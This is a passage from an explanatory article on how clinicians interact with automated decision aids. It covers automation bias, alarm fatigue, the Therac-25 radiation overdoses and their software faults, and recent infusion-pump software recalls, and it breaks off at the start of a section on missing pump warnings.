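# Human operators and automated decision aids in safety-critical medical software

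## What do automated decision aids do, and what is left to the operator?

A decision aid is software that gives a clinician a calculation, warning, classification or recommendation to act on. Some decision aids are built into machines, such as infusion pumps, which push a drug into a vein at a set rate, and radiotherapy machines, which aim radiation at a tumour. Others appear on a screen, such as prescribing systems that flag dangerous drug combinations and programs that mark suspicious patches on mammograms. Decision aids are now ordinary hospital equipment. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes Parkview Health, an 11-hospital group in the American Midwest that has 3,500 infusion pumps of one model alone.

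This software is safety-critical because a failure can injure or kill. Most of it leaves the last step to an operator, who is the doctor, nurse or technician using it at the point of care. The operator is supposed to use the output and also notice when it is wrong, and most problems arise in the second task.

### What the software does

An infusion pump or a radiotherapy machine delivers a dose that people have chosen. The operator has to enter the right numbers and then trust that the display matches what is reaching the patient. The display did not match the delivered dose on the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s.

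Patient monitors and prescribing systems warn their operators with alarms and alerts. An alarm is a device's signal about a patient or about the device itself, such as a falling oxygen level or a blocked line, while an alert is an on-screen warning in record or prescribing software. The operator must decide whether each warning is true and whether it calls for action. Many warnings don't call for action, and staff who have received enough of these respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue.

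Some decision aids classify images. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* gives the example of a skin-cancer tool that labels a picture of a lesion benign or malignant. The doctor can look at the same picture before deciding. Other aids make recommendations. For example, a calculator suggests a new drug rate, or a language model proposes a diagnosis from a description of a case.

One device may do several of these jobs. A "smart" infusion pump carries out a setting and also holds a drug library, a list of the concentrations and dose ranges that the hospital allows. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* explains that the pump alerts users when they program it outside those limits.

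Automating classification and recommendation changes the operator's role more than automating the older jobs does. A laboratory analyser supplies data for the clinician to interpret. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that newer systems supply the interpretation itself, which goes straight into the clinician's deliberation. Sánchez argues that the clinician and the system have to be measured working together to find out whether the model's accuracy carries over to the clinician, as people often assume it does.

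Interpretation is also the main use of medical AI today. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorted the 1,357 entries on the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 list of AI-enabled devices. Software that interprets images or signals made up 57.5%, decision support and prediction 28.0%, and treatment planning and support 7.7%. The list counts regulatory decisions, so a new version of an old product can appear as a separate entry. Research has a similar focus. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and 26 concerned choosing or planning treatment. In these arrangements, the AI may act as an assistant or second reader, sort cases and pass some to a person, or draft something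 for a person to verify and sign.

### One infusion order, from prescription to delivery

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage separately, anywhere from not at all to completely, so the stages are a useful way to see what a machine has taken over.

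Take an order for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots and causes bleeding in overdose. The numbers here are invented. The doctor wants 12 units per kilogram of body weight per hour, the patient weighs 80 kg, and the bag holds 100 units per millilitre. The pump needs a rate in millilitres per hour:

rate = dose × weight ÷ concentration = 12 × 80 ÷ 100 = 9.6 mL/h

The record system acquires information by taking the weight from the patient's chart, and the nurse acquires more by scanning the barcodes on the wristband and the bag. Software analyses this information by doing the arithmetic above and comparing the dose with the library's limits. The doctor chooses the dose and a pharmacist approves it, though some hospitals automate part of this stage. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes calculators that guide nurses on how far to change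 a heparin or insulin infusion as monitoring results come in. Finally, the pump carries out the action by running its motor at the speed that gives 9.6 mL/h. An error at any stage can carry through to the later ones.

How much of this the nurse does by hand depends on the hospital. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* notes that when a pump isn't linked to the patient's record, the nurse types in the settings, and the pump depends on that entry being right and on the bag going to the right patient. At Parkview, the pump and the record are linked. Scanning a barcode sends the approved order to a particular channel of the pump and fills in the rate on its screen, and the nurse reviews the rate and presses accept. Afterwards the pump sends a record of what it delivered to the chart, and the nurse reviews and accepts that too. Giuliano and colleagues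 cite a reduction of about 86% in manual keystrokes with this kind of automatic programming.

Having the nurse accept a number instead of typing it removes many chances to mistype. But the nurse may then press accept on a number such as 9.6 without giving it even the attention that typing it requires.

Regulators distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives one. European device law bases this distinction on the manufacturer's intended purpose, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that an AI system's practical influence lies in how people behave. If nurses always accept a heparin calculator's suggestion, the calculator in effect determines the dose, even if its manual describes it as advice.

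### Names for what goes wrong

Researchers and regulators have terms for the ways this division of work fails.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | The tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other available evidence justifies | A doctor gives more weight to a "low risk" infection score than to the feverish, confused patient in the bed. |
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong automated recommendation | A nurse raises an insulin rate on a calculator's advice when the patient's blood sugar is already low. |
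| Omission error | Failing to notice or act on a problem because the software did not flag it | A radiologist misses a visible fracture that the image reader left unmarked. |
| Under-reliance | Ignoring or rejecting automated advice that is correct | A doctor dismisses a correct allergy alert and prescribes the penicillin. |
| Use error | An action or omission by the user that leads to a result neither the user nor the manufacturer intended; the term assigns no blame | A nurse enters 96 instead of 9.6 on a keypad with a stiff decimal key. |
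| Hidden fault | A defect in code, configuration or data that produces no sign the operator can recognise until a particular condition occurs | A dosing program rounds correctly for every patient except infants under one kilogram. |

A commission error indicates automation bias only if the operator could have found contrary evidence. A nurse who follows a wrong rate with no other information to go on has made a commission error, but had no contrary evidence to underweight. Two older terms, from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on automation in general, partly overlap with these. They called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

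The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied how people's attention changes when a computer monitors the instruments for them. In one study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. They described automation bias as the use of automated cues in a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

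A laboratory experiment from the same programme shows the effect more clearly because it had a comparison group without the aid. Skitka, in *Automation*, reports on 80 students who used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students with the aid followed it 3.92 times on average.

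Still, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

Afterwards, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. They relied on it even though they underestimated its accuracy, which suggests that scepticism alone does not make people check. The students were undergraduates earning course credit, and no lives were at stake. But a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Measuring how often clinicians make these errors requires experiments on clinicians.

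### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

Suppose a decision aid is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, a nurse sees 20 outputs a shift, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. The nurse will meet one error every 50 shifts on average. Finding it takes more than eight hours of checking, nearly all of it spent on correct outputs. Skipping any one check will almost certainly do no harm, and it gives the nurse more time for a patient who is waiting.

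The classic account, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates most medical software and is about chemical plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, plus watching the machine and taking over when it fails, whether or not people are good at these tasks.

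Operators also lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice by the time the machine fails. The machine fails when something unusual is going on, which takes more skill to handle than normal operation. An operator who must suddenly take over from a computer has also had no chance to get a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

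This argument applies closely to Parkview's pumps. Nurses there program the pumps by hand during resuscitation, trauma care and rapid-response calls, and when the system is down. As automatic programming becomes routine, manual programming becomes a skill used mainly in emergencies. Parkview's staff knew the pumps well, having operated them manually since 2009. Bainbridge worried about this situation, in which the first people to supervise an automated system have skills from manual operation that their successors will lack.

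Citing N. H. Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, she says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if the computer has the job because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only assess whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the computer was there to improve on.

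Bainbridge's paper is an argument illustrated with examples, and not all of it applies to a hospital. Nurses move between patients rather than watching one pump for half an hour. The 2010 review fits a ward better, since it found that complacency about automation appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Some checks are also possible, as anyone with a pocket calculator can redo the heparin calculation in seconds. Bainbridge's "impossible task" is closest to literally true for a radiotherapy plan or a neural network's reading of a scan, which nobody can redo that way.

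Operators also differ in what they can see. A doctor using the skin-cancer tool can look at the lesion itself, but a nurse at a pump has a screen whose contents come from the same software that may be at fault. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", as happened at Parkview when the rate field on the pumps stopped filling in after upgrades to the pharmacy and record systems. Nurses saw the empty field and reported it, which they could not have done if the upgrades had filled it with a plausible wrong number. The hospital dismissed the idea that the upgrades were to blame until pump data showed 80 to 90 failures over the previous two months and more than 900 in the first two weeks of the current one.

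### How the failures combine

Three kinds of failure recur in the accidents and experiments in this field: operators trust a wrong output, warnings are too numerous or too unclear to act on, and the screen looks normal despite a software fault. These failures can occur separately, but each makes the others more dangerous.

In an invented case involving the same heparin order, a hospital upgrades its record system overnight, and the scales on one ward start sending weights in pounds to a field that the software treats as kilograms. The 80 kg patient is recorded as weighing 176 kg. The same formula now gives 21.1 mL/h, more than twice the right rate. The drug library sets its limit per kilogram, and the dose per recorded kilogram is still 12, so no alert appears. The nurse scans the bag, sees 21.1 already filled in on an order that a pharmacist has approved, and accepts it. The weight is on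 a different screen. At three in the morning the patient begins to bleed internally and the heart monitor sounds an alarm. It has sounded nine times that night because of a loose electrode, and the nurse silences it from the doorway. When a doctor notices the bruising at seven, the pump still shows a normal infusion.

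## How did the Therac-25 overdose patients while its operators saw no danger?

In the hypothetical heparin case, the pump's screen looks normal while the patient bleeds. Something similar happened to real patients on the Therac-25, a machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. The six known overdoses took place between June 1985 and January 1987.

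Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, depositions and regulators' files because nobody ever held an official inquiry. The table follows their account and gives doses in rads, the unit used at the time. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it.

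| Date and place | What the operator saw | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | No record; the printout feature was off | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | "H-tilt" and "no dose", five times | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | No record | No figure; less than in the 1987 accident | Skin ulcer and grafts; survived with minor disability |
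| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | "Malfunction 54" and a very low dose | 16,500–25,000 | Died after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | "Malfunction 54" | About 25,000 when AECL recreated the fault | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | No dose, then "flatness" | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April |

The patients' doses are estimates reconstructed after the accidents. Clinics that simulated the faults got very different totals because each machine fired a different number of pulses in the roughly 0.3 seconds before the beam cut out.

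Sources also differ on the number of deaths. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives at least six. *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills* (Moseley, Park and Wang, 2026), a published debate between medical physicists, gives three deaths among five patients. The case histories in Leveson and Turner support three deaths among six patients: both Tyler patients and the man treated at Yakima in 1987, who already had terminal cancer.

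### One machine, two beams

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. It used the electrons directly to treat tumours near the body's surface. For deeper tumours, it fired the beam at a target to produce X-rays.

Each mode needed its own equipment in the beam's path, and a turntable carried both sets. In the electron position, scanning magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. In the X-ray position, the beam hit the target, and the resulting X-rays passed through a flattener, a cone-shaped filter that evened them out. The flattener absorbed most of the X-rays, so the machine needed about 100 times the beam current it used for electrons to deliver a useful dose. The turntable also had a "field-light" position, meant for use with the beam off, which held only a mirror and a lamp to show the operator where the beam would land.

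The X-ray mode uses 100 times the beam current of the electron mode because the target and flattener block most of the beam's energy. If the machine produces that current while the turntable is in another position, the target and flattener are not in the beam's path, and the patient receives a concentrated electron beam that is far too strong.

Older machines with two modes had electromechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless the turntable was in the right place. The Therac-20, which AECL had developed with the French company CGR, had these interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the scanning. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for much of this protection and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing routines from the earlier machines.

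### The treatment at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after surgery for a tumour on his back. His prescribed dose that day was 180 rads of electrons. The centre had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident.

The operator positioned the patient face down, left the shielded room and typed the prescription at the console. She was experienced and typed fast. She noticed she had entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter, and pressed return several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed the settings as "verified", then "beam ready". She pressed B to turn the beam on.

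After a moment the machine shut down. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", the latter indicating a low-priority problem. A sheet on the side of the machine defined Malfunction 54 as "dose input 2", and nothing else at the centre explained the term. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, adds that AECL had expected only its own developers to use these messages.

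The dose display showed 6 monitor units delivered, against the 202 the operator had requested. This suggested that the dose was "too low". She pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine shut down again with the same message and reading.

Inside the room, the man had felt something like hot coffee on his back and heard a buzzing. After eight earlier treatments, he knew this was wrong and was getting up to find help when the second burst came. He felt as if his hand was leaving his body. He went to the door and pounded on it. The operator could normally see and hear patients from outside the room, but that day the video link was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

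The overdose itself caused the reading of 6. The machine measured dose with ion chambers, and the beam was so dense that it saturated them. A saturated chamber gives a low reading, so the console showed a massive overdose as an underdose.

Any experienced operator would have pressed P, the one key needed to resume treatment after a pause. A more serious "suspend" required a full reset. The machine often stopped or delayed treatment, and in her experience this had only been an inconvenience. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her training had taught her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. This insensitivity is called alarm fatigue, and operators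 also had no way to understand the one message that mattered.

The word "verified" on the console was a weaker assurance than it seemed. Operators set the field size and the machine's angle by hand in the treatment room, then typed the values at the console, and the software compared the two. When operators complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the treatment-room values by pressing return, which meant the software was comparing those values with copies of themselves. A sample screen from 1984 shows "verified" beside the angles, field sizes and accessories, but nothing beside the beam type or energy. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) analyses the case in terms of what the operator could know, and points out that she could not tell whether the machine had accepted her edit.

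The operator acted on a wrong output, but she showed little automation bias, because almost all her evidence came from the same machine. The people who saw the patient afterwards had more evidence. A doctor examined him immediately, saw intense reddening, and suspected only an electric shock. The hospital physicist found the machine's calibration within limits, and staff treated other patients on it for the rest of the day.

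### How a fast edit left the beam and the turntable in different modes

The cause was a race condition, a software fault in which the result depends on the relative timing of tasks that run at the same time. Leveson and Turner base their explanation on the description AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and they say this description leaves some questions unanswered.

The software had a keyboard handler that read the operator's typing, a routine named Datent ("data entry") that prepared the beam, and a task named Hand that moved the turntable. These ran at the same time and communicated through shared variables, memory that several tasks can read or change. One variable was a flag for completed data entry. Another held the mode and energy in two bytes. Datent used the high byte to look up the beam settings, and Hand used the low byte to position the turntable.

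At Tyler the sequence went as follows:

1. The operator typed "x". The keyboard handler stored X-ray mode in the shared variable. Datent read the high byte, loaded the X-ray settings, and began setting the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
2. She filled in the remaining entries and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard handler set the flag for completed data entry.
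3. She moved back up, changed "x" to "e", and returned to the command line, all before the 8 seconds had run out. The keyboard handler put electron mode into the shared variable, and Hand read the low byte and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The software was supposed to watch for edits while it set the magnets. It did so only while a second flag was on, and it turned that flag off after the first of several magnets. Her edit came after that, so the software did not register it.
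5. When the magnets were ready, Datent checked the flag for completed data entry. The flag recorded that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, and did not change if the cursor left again. Datent handed over to the next phase of treatment and did not run again, so it never read the new mode.

| Moment | Mode on the screen | Turntable | Beam settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first entry | X-ray | X-ray | X-ray |
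| After the edit | Electron | Moving to electron | X-ray |
| When the operator presses B | Electron | Electron | X-ray |

The screen and the turntable both matched the prescription. Only the beam settings were wrong, and the console did not show them. The software seems not to have checked the beam settings against the turntable's position.

The Tyler operator's skill was part of the cause. The operator had become very good at the console and worked faster than its designers had allowed for, while a beginner would probably have taken longer than 8 seconds to make the correction. This differs from the problem that worried Bainbridge, which was that operators of automated systems would lose their skill.

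### How a physicist and an operator reproduced it

The day after the accident, two AECL engineers tested the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, said that he asked whether there had been other overexposures and that AECL staff told him they knew of none. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April.

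Four days later, the same operator prepared to treat a man for skin cancer on the side of his face. She again typed "x", corrected it to "e", saw "beam ready" and turned on the beam. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and then the patient moaning. The display showed Malfunction 54. The patient told Hager that he had seen a flash and heard a sizzling like frying eggs. He died on 1 May, and the autopsy showed radiation injury to the brain.

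Hager took the machine out of service and investigated with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They repeated the sequence until, with much effort, they made Malfunction 54 appear. The fault depended on the speed of the editing, and Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. He then measured a dose of about 804 rads, realised that his ion chamber had saturated, adjusted the set-up, and found that the true dose was above 4,000 rads.

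The next day an AECL engineer called to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him to perform the procedure faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine. AECL measured a dose of 25,000 rads at the centre of the field.

The fault appeared only when a practised operator used the machine, and AECL's engineers had tested it without one. AECL had also learned little from years of use for a similar reason. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when questioned he explained that he meant hours of use. Most of that use would have involved ordinary entries at ordinary speeds.

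The same bug turned up on the Therac-20, where students exposed it. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, heard about Tyler and tried to reproduce the problem on the centre's Therac-20, at first without success. But he had noticed that fuses and breakers blew, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started on the machine, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. The students made many kinds of mistakes and edited their entries in odd ways. Borger experimented and found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and that the Therac-25 bug was the cause. Independent circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam from turning on, so the centre had put up with the fault as a nuisance since acquiring the machine.

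### The counter at Yakima

On 17 January 1987, a different fault caused the Therac-25 at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital to overdose a man who had been prescribed a total of 86 rads. The operator delivered 7 of those rads in two small film exposures, then went into the room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment. To bring the turntable back, the operator gave the "set" command, either in the room or at the console (accounts differ). He then saw "beam ready" and pressed B to turn on the beam.

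The machine paused after five or six seconds, and the console showed no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed. The machine paused again and displayed "flatness" as the reason. Over the intercom, the operator heard the patient say something he couldn't make out. When he went in, the patient described a burning feeling in his chest. The console showed only 7 rads, the total from the film exposures made before the treatment.

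The turntable was still in the field-light position, which has no ion chamber. That would explain why the console showed no dose. The full 25 MeV beam had come on with no target and no scanning, and scattered off the mirror into the patient.

A software check should have prevented this. While the machine waited for set-up to finish, a routine named Set-Up Test ran over and over, several hundred times for each patient. On every pass it added 1 to a variable named Class3. Another task read Class3. If the value was anything other than zero, it checked the turntable's position, and if the value was zero, it skipped the check. Class3 was one byte long, and one byte can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 brought it back to the start:

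(255 + 1) mod 256 = 0

The software therefore skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as Class3 rolled over to zero.

Any fixed nonzero number would have meant "check needed". AECL repaired the software by storing such a number on each pass instead of adding 1.

The Hamilton accident may have had the same cause, since the display there also showed no dose. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought it probably did. Leveson and Turner treat this as speculation and say that nobody can determine which software errors, if any, caused the 1985 accidents at Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima.

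### What delayed the discovery

The first warning came in June 1985, ten months before Hager's experiment, when a patient at Marietta told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. About two weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, saw a matching red patch on her back, as if a burn had gone through her body. At some point he asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without the scanning that spreads it. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient sued in November, and AECL still did not investigate.

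After the Hamilton accident in July, AECL investigated but could not reproduce the malfunction. Its engineers suspected one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position, so they redesigned the way the machine read the switches. AECL then told hospitals that the analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. It also told the FDA that it only suspected a cause and could not be firm about it.

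Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from the failure probability of a microswitch, typically about 1 in 100,000, combined with the other interlocks. If an accident used to need one failure and now also needs a second, independent one with that probability, the calculated risk falls by a factor of 100,000. But the calculation covers only accidents that start with a faulty switch. If the cause was in the software, the new switch logic may have made no difference.

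In December 1985, a woman at Yakima developed red stripes on her hip after a treatment. The staff considered whether the slotted trays that hold shielding blocks had caused them, but had already thrown the trays away. They ruled out her chemotherapy. They also X-rayed the heating pad she slept with and found that its wires did not match the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, the company replied that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury, gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that, given the claimed improvement in safety, the staff had not believed that the machine could have malfunctioned.

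The Yakima staff came closer to automation bias than the Tyler operator did. Their patient had an unexplained burn in the shape of a machine part, but they gave more weight to assurances about the machine than to the burn. Still, they were thorough, and AECL's reply left out the facts that would have changed their minds. Hamilton had already reported an injury, and the Marietta patient had sued. Users learned about the accidents mostly from each other. US law at the time required manufacturers to report such injuries to the FDA, but did not require hospitals to report them to anyone.

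AECL's safety analysis had given the company no reason to suspect the software. In March 1983 AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the failures that could combine to cause it. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. The tree included computer failures, but apparently only hardware ones. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

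Experience could not have supported numbers like these. Leveson says that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the accident rate after *n* treatments without an accident is 3/*n*. Even after 30,000 such treatments, the true rate could therefore plausibly have been as high as 1 in 10,000. That estimate also assumes that future treatments resemble past ones, but operators were getting faster.

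Before the Tyler accidents, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended a device to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November 1985 the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to install one, but AECL did not do so at the time. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to suspend treatment, which would have disabled the P key in those cases. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

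Only the patients' injuries revealed how serious the problem was. *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, a later review of radiotherapy accidents, concludes that staff should report and follow up patients' reactions and investigate every report of abnormal machine behaviour.

### Would fixing the bugs have been enough?

Four days after the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to users telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape the switch contacts open as a temporary remedy. The FDA objected that the letter did not mention the defect or the hazard, and in May 1986 it declared the machine defective. AECL and the FDA were still negotiating a full set of corrections when the Yakima machine overdosed its second patient.

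Leveson and Turner conclude that repairing individual flaws does not make such a system safe, because "there will always be another bug". The Therac-25's history supports this conclusion. AECL modified the Yakima machine in September 1985 in response to the Hamilton accident, but both Yakima overdoses happened after that. Correcting the Tyler bug would not have fixed the counter flaw. By February 1987 the FDA knew of two more defects: some of the editing keys could start the beam if the operator pressed them after typing B, and the software silently replaced a very low prescribed dose with a stored value.

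The Therac-20 offers a rough comparison because it had the same bug, but its hardware made the bug harmless. The two machines differed in other ways, so this is not a clean experiment, but the blown fuses at Chicago show that the fault occurred repeatedly and that the Therac-20's circuits stopped it each time. The hardware also kept the bug hidden. AECL borrowed Therac-20 routines that had never hurt anyone for the Therac-25's electron mode, but the Therac-25 lacked the circuits that had made them safe. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know the routines had been reused until after the accidents.

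*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) complicates the case for hardware. It built formal models of the Therac-20 and Therac-25 and computed which departures from normal operation each could tolerate. The Therac-20 tolerated strictly more, but the two were equal once the study changed the Therac-25 model so that the terminal refused the B key until the flattener was in place. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) ran a similar analysis and also found that the Therac-25 could not tolerate re-selecting the mode, while repeated presses of the enter key did no harm.

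So a software interlock can do as well as a hardware one in a model. The 2023 model is simplified, and its dangerous sequence is a change from electrons to X-rays, the reverse of the edit at Tyler. More importantly, its repair assumes that the software has reliable information about the flattener's position. The real Therac-25's software checked the turntable's position, but the counter at Yakima disabled that check. A software interlock's reliability depends on the rest of the program, which in this case had several other faults.

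AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima if hospitals had already had them. Fixing the editing bug could not have prevented it, because the Yakima fault was in a different part of the program. A new circuit in the same plan would probably have been what prevented it. The circuit would shut off the beam after a single abnormally high pulse, whatever the software was doing, so it would have worked even against a bug that nobody had yet found.

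The final plan, from July 1987, fixed both known bugs and made more than 20 other software changes. It also added the single-pulse circuit, an independent sensor on the turntable, and interlocks that blocked the beam if the turntable was in the wrong place. Any dose-related interruption would now suspend treatment, and readable messages replaced the malfunction numbers. A consultant then inspected the code for scanning and energy selection and found no faulty path through it, but could not express high confidence in it. AECL therefore added interlocks independent of the computer for those functions too. Leveson and Turner, writing six years later, list no further overdoses. That fits their argument, but with only eleven machines it is weak evidence that the changes worked.

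They are less convincing when they call the operator interface "really a side issue", because it made the overdoses worse even though it did not cause them. AECL estimated that each attempt at Yakima in 1987 delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so pressing P roughly doubled the dose. At Tyler, a message that the dose might have been far too high would have given Hager a reason to keep the machine out of service in April. Leveson's 1995 account lists the interface among the causes.

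The Therac-25 accidents were also unusual in that the machine's faults were coding errors. Leveson (2017), looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, writes that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers specified but the specification is wrong. A search for coding errors will not find a mistake in the specification, which strengthens the case for independent protection.

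Medical physicists still disagree about what else to learn from the case. Moseley, who worked at AECL as a student, argues in a debate published with colleagues that it is a reason to leave clinical software to professional engineers. Park replies that people who understood the clinic might have kept the hardware interlocks and written clearer error messages. Both agree that independent safety mechanisms are needed, and Moseley says all manufacturers later separated beam monitoring and control from tasks such as the user interface.

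At the first meeting of Therac-25 users, in 1986, several described safety hardware that their hospitals had added without waiting for AECL. The Vancouver clinic had fitted an interlock that checked the current from the electron gun. AECL called the interlock redundant, but the users disagreed.

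## Why do software faults stay hidden in medical devices and hospital systems?

The Therac-25's editing fault appeared only when an operator typed quickly, so two years of ordinary treatments at Tyler did not expose it. Rare conditions hide faults in newer devices too. Other faults are hard to notice because they remove a warning that nobody was expecting, turn an unusual entry into a plausible wrong answer, or stop a rule from working when nobody is watching for its output. In many of these cases the software never crashed or showed an error, and people found the fault through patients' symptoms, a question from another doctor, or luck.

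### Rare conditions, and repairs that add faults

In November 2025, Fresenius Kabi wrote to hospitals about two software faults in its Ivenix infusion pump. They affected version 5.10.1 and every earlier version. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* describes both faults.

The first fault occurs only when a nurse enters a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, the rate is over the drug library's limit, and the nurse then presses "Back" or "OK". The pump goes into an alarm state and its screen freezes. If the nurse was changing a running infusion, the infusion can stop. Most people type 10 rather than 0010, so a pump can run for a long time without the fault appearing.

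The second fault is less obvious than a frozen screen. A pump that has run on its battery for a long time can misreport the remaining charge and shut down without the usual warnings at 30, 15, 5 and 1 minutes. The risk rises with battery use, so a new pump on a test bench is the least likely to show the problem. By 18 November, Fresenius Kabi had reported two serious injuries associated with the faults, and no deaths.

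Version 5.10.2 corrected both faults and introduced another. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, the pump can report a false battery-health value, typically 69%, and sound a "Battery Extremely Low" alarm. It then shuts down within five minutes unless someone plugs it in.

The November letter had told hospitals to check battery health after installing 5.10.2, and to replace both batteries in any pump at 70% or below. Under those instructions, a technician who saw a false 69% had reason to think the battery was worn. The FDA does not report that this misled anyone, but a reading of 0% or 400% would have been much harder to mistake for a real one.

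Fresenius Kabi had reported no serious injuries or deaths from the new fault by 30 April 2026. It told hospitals to keep the pumps plugged in at all times and expected to release another update in July. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall LVP software of the Ivenix Infusion System (IIS)* (2026) attributed the fault to software design and still listed the recall as open in June.

Fresenius Kabi had already recommended an update in January 2025, to version 5.10, because of faults in versions 5.9.2 and earlier, the trade magazine 24x7 reported. One of these faults disabled the pump if staff paused an alarm's sound 70 times or more. Like the counter fault at Yakima, it depended on a number of repetitions that was unlikely in testing but possible on a busy ward. Hospitals that installed 5.10 still had the leading-zeros and battery faults. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that the FDA had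 sent the company a warning letter in 2024, after inspectors found that it took too long to investigate problems and had not documented the risk of some of them.

### When silence looks like approval

A smart pump's drug library can include hard limits, which block a dose, and soft limits, which trigger a warning that the clinician can override. In April 2026, ICU Medical told hospitals that its Plum Solo and Plum Duo pumps might not show the soft-limit warning.

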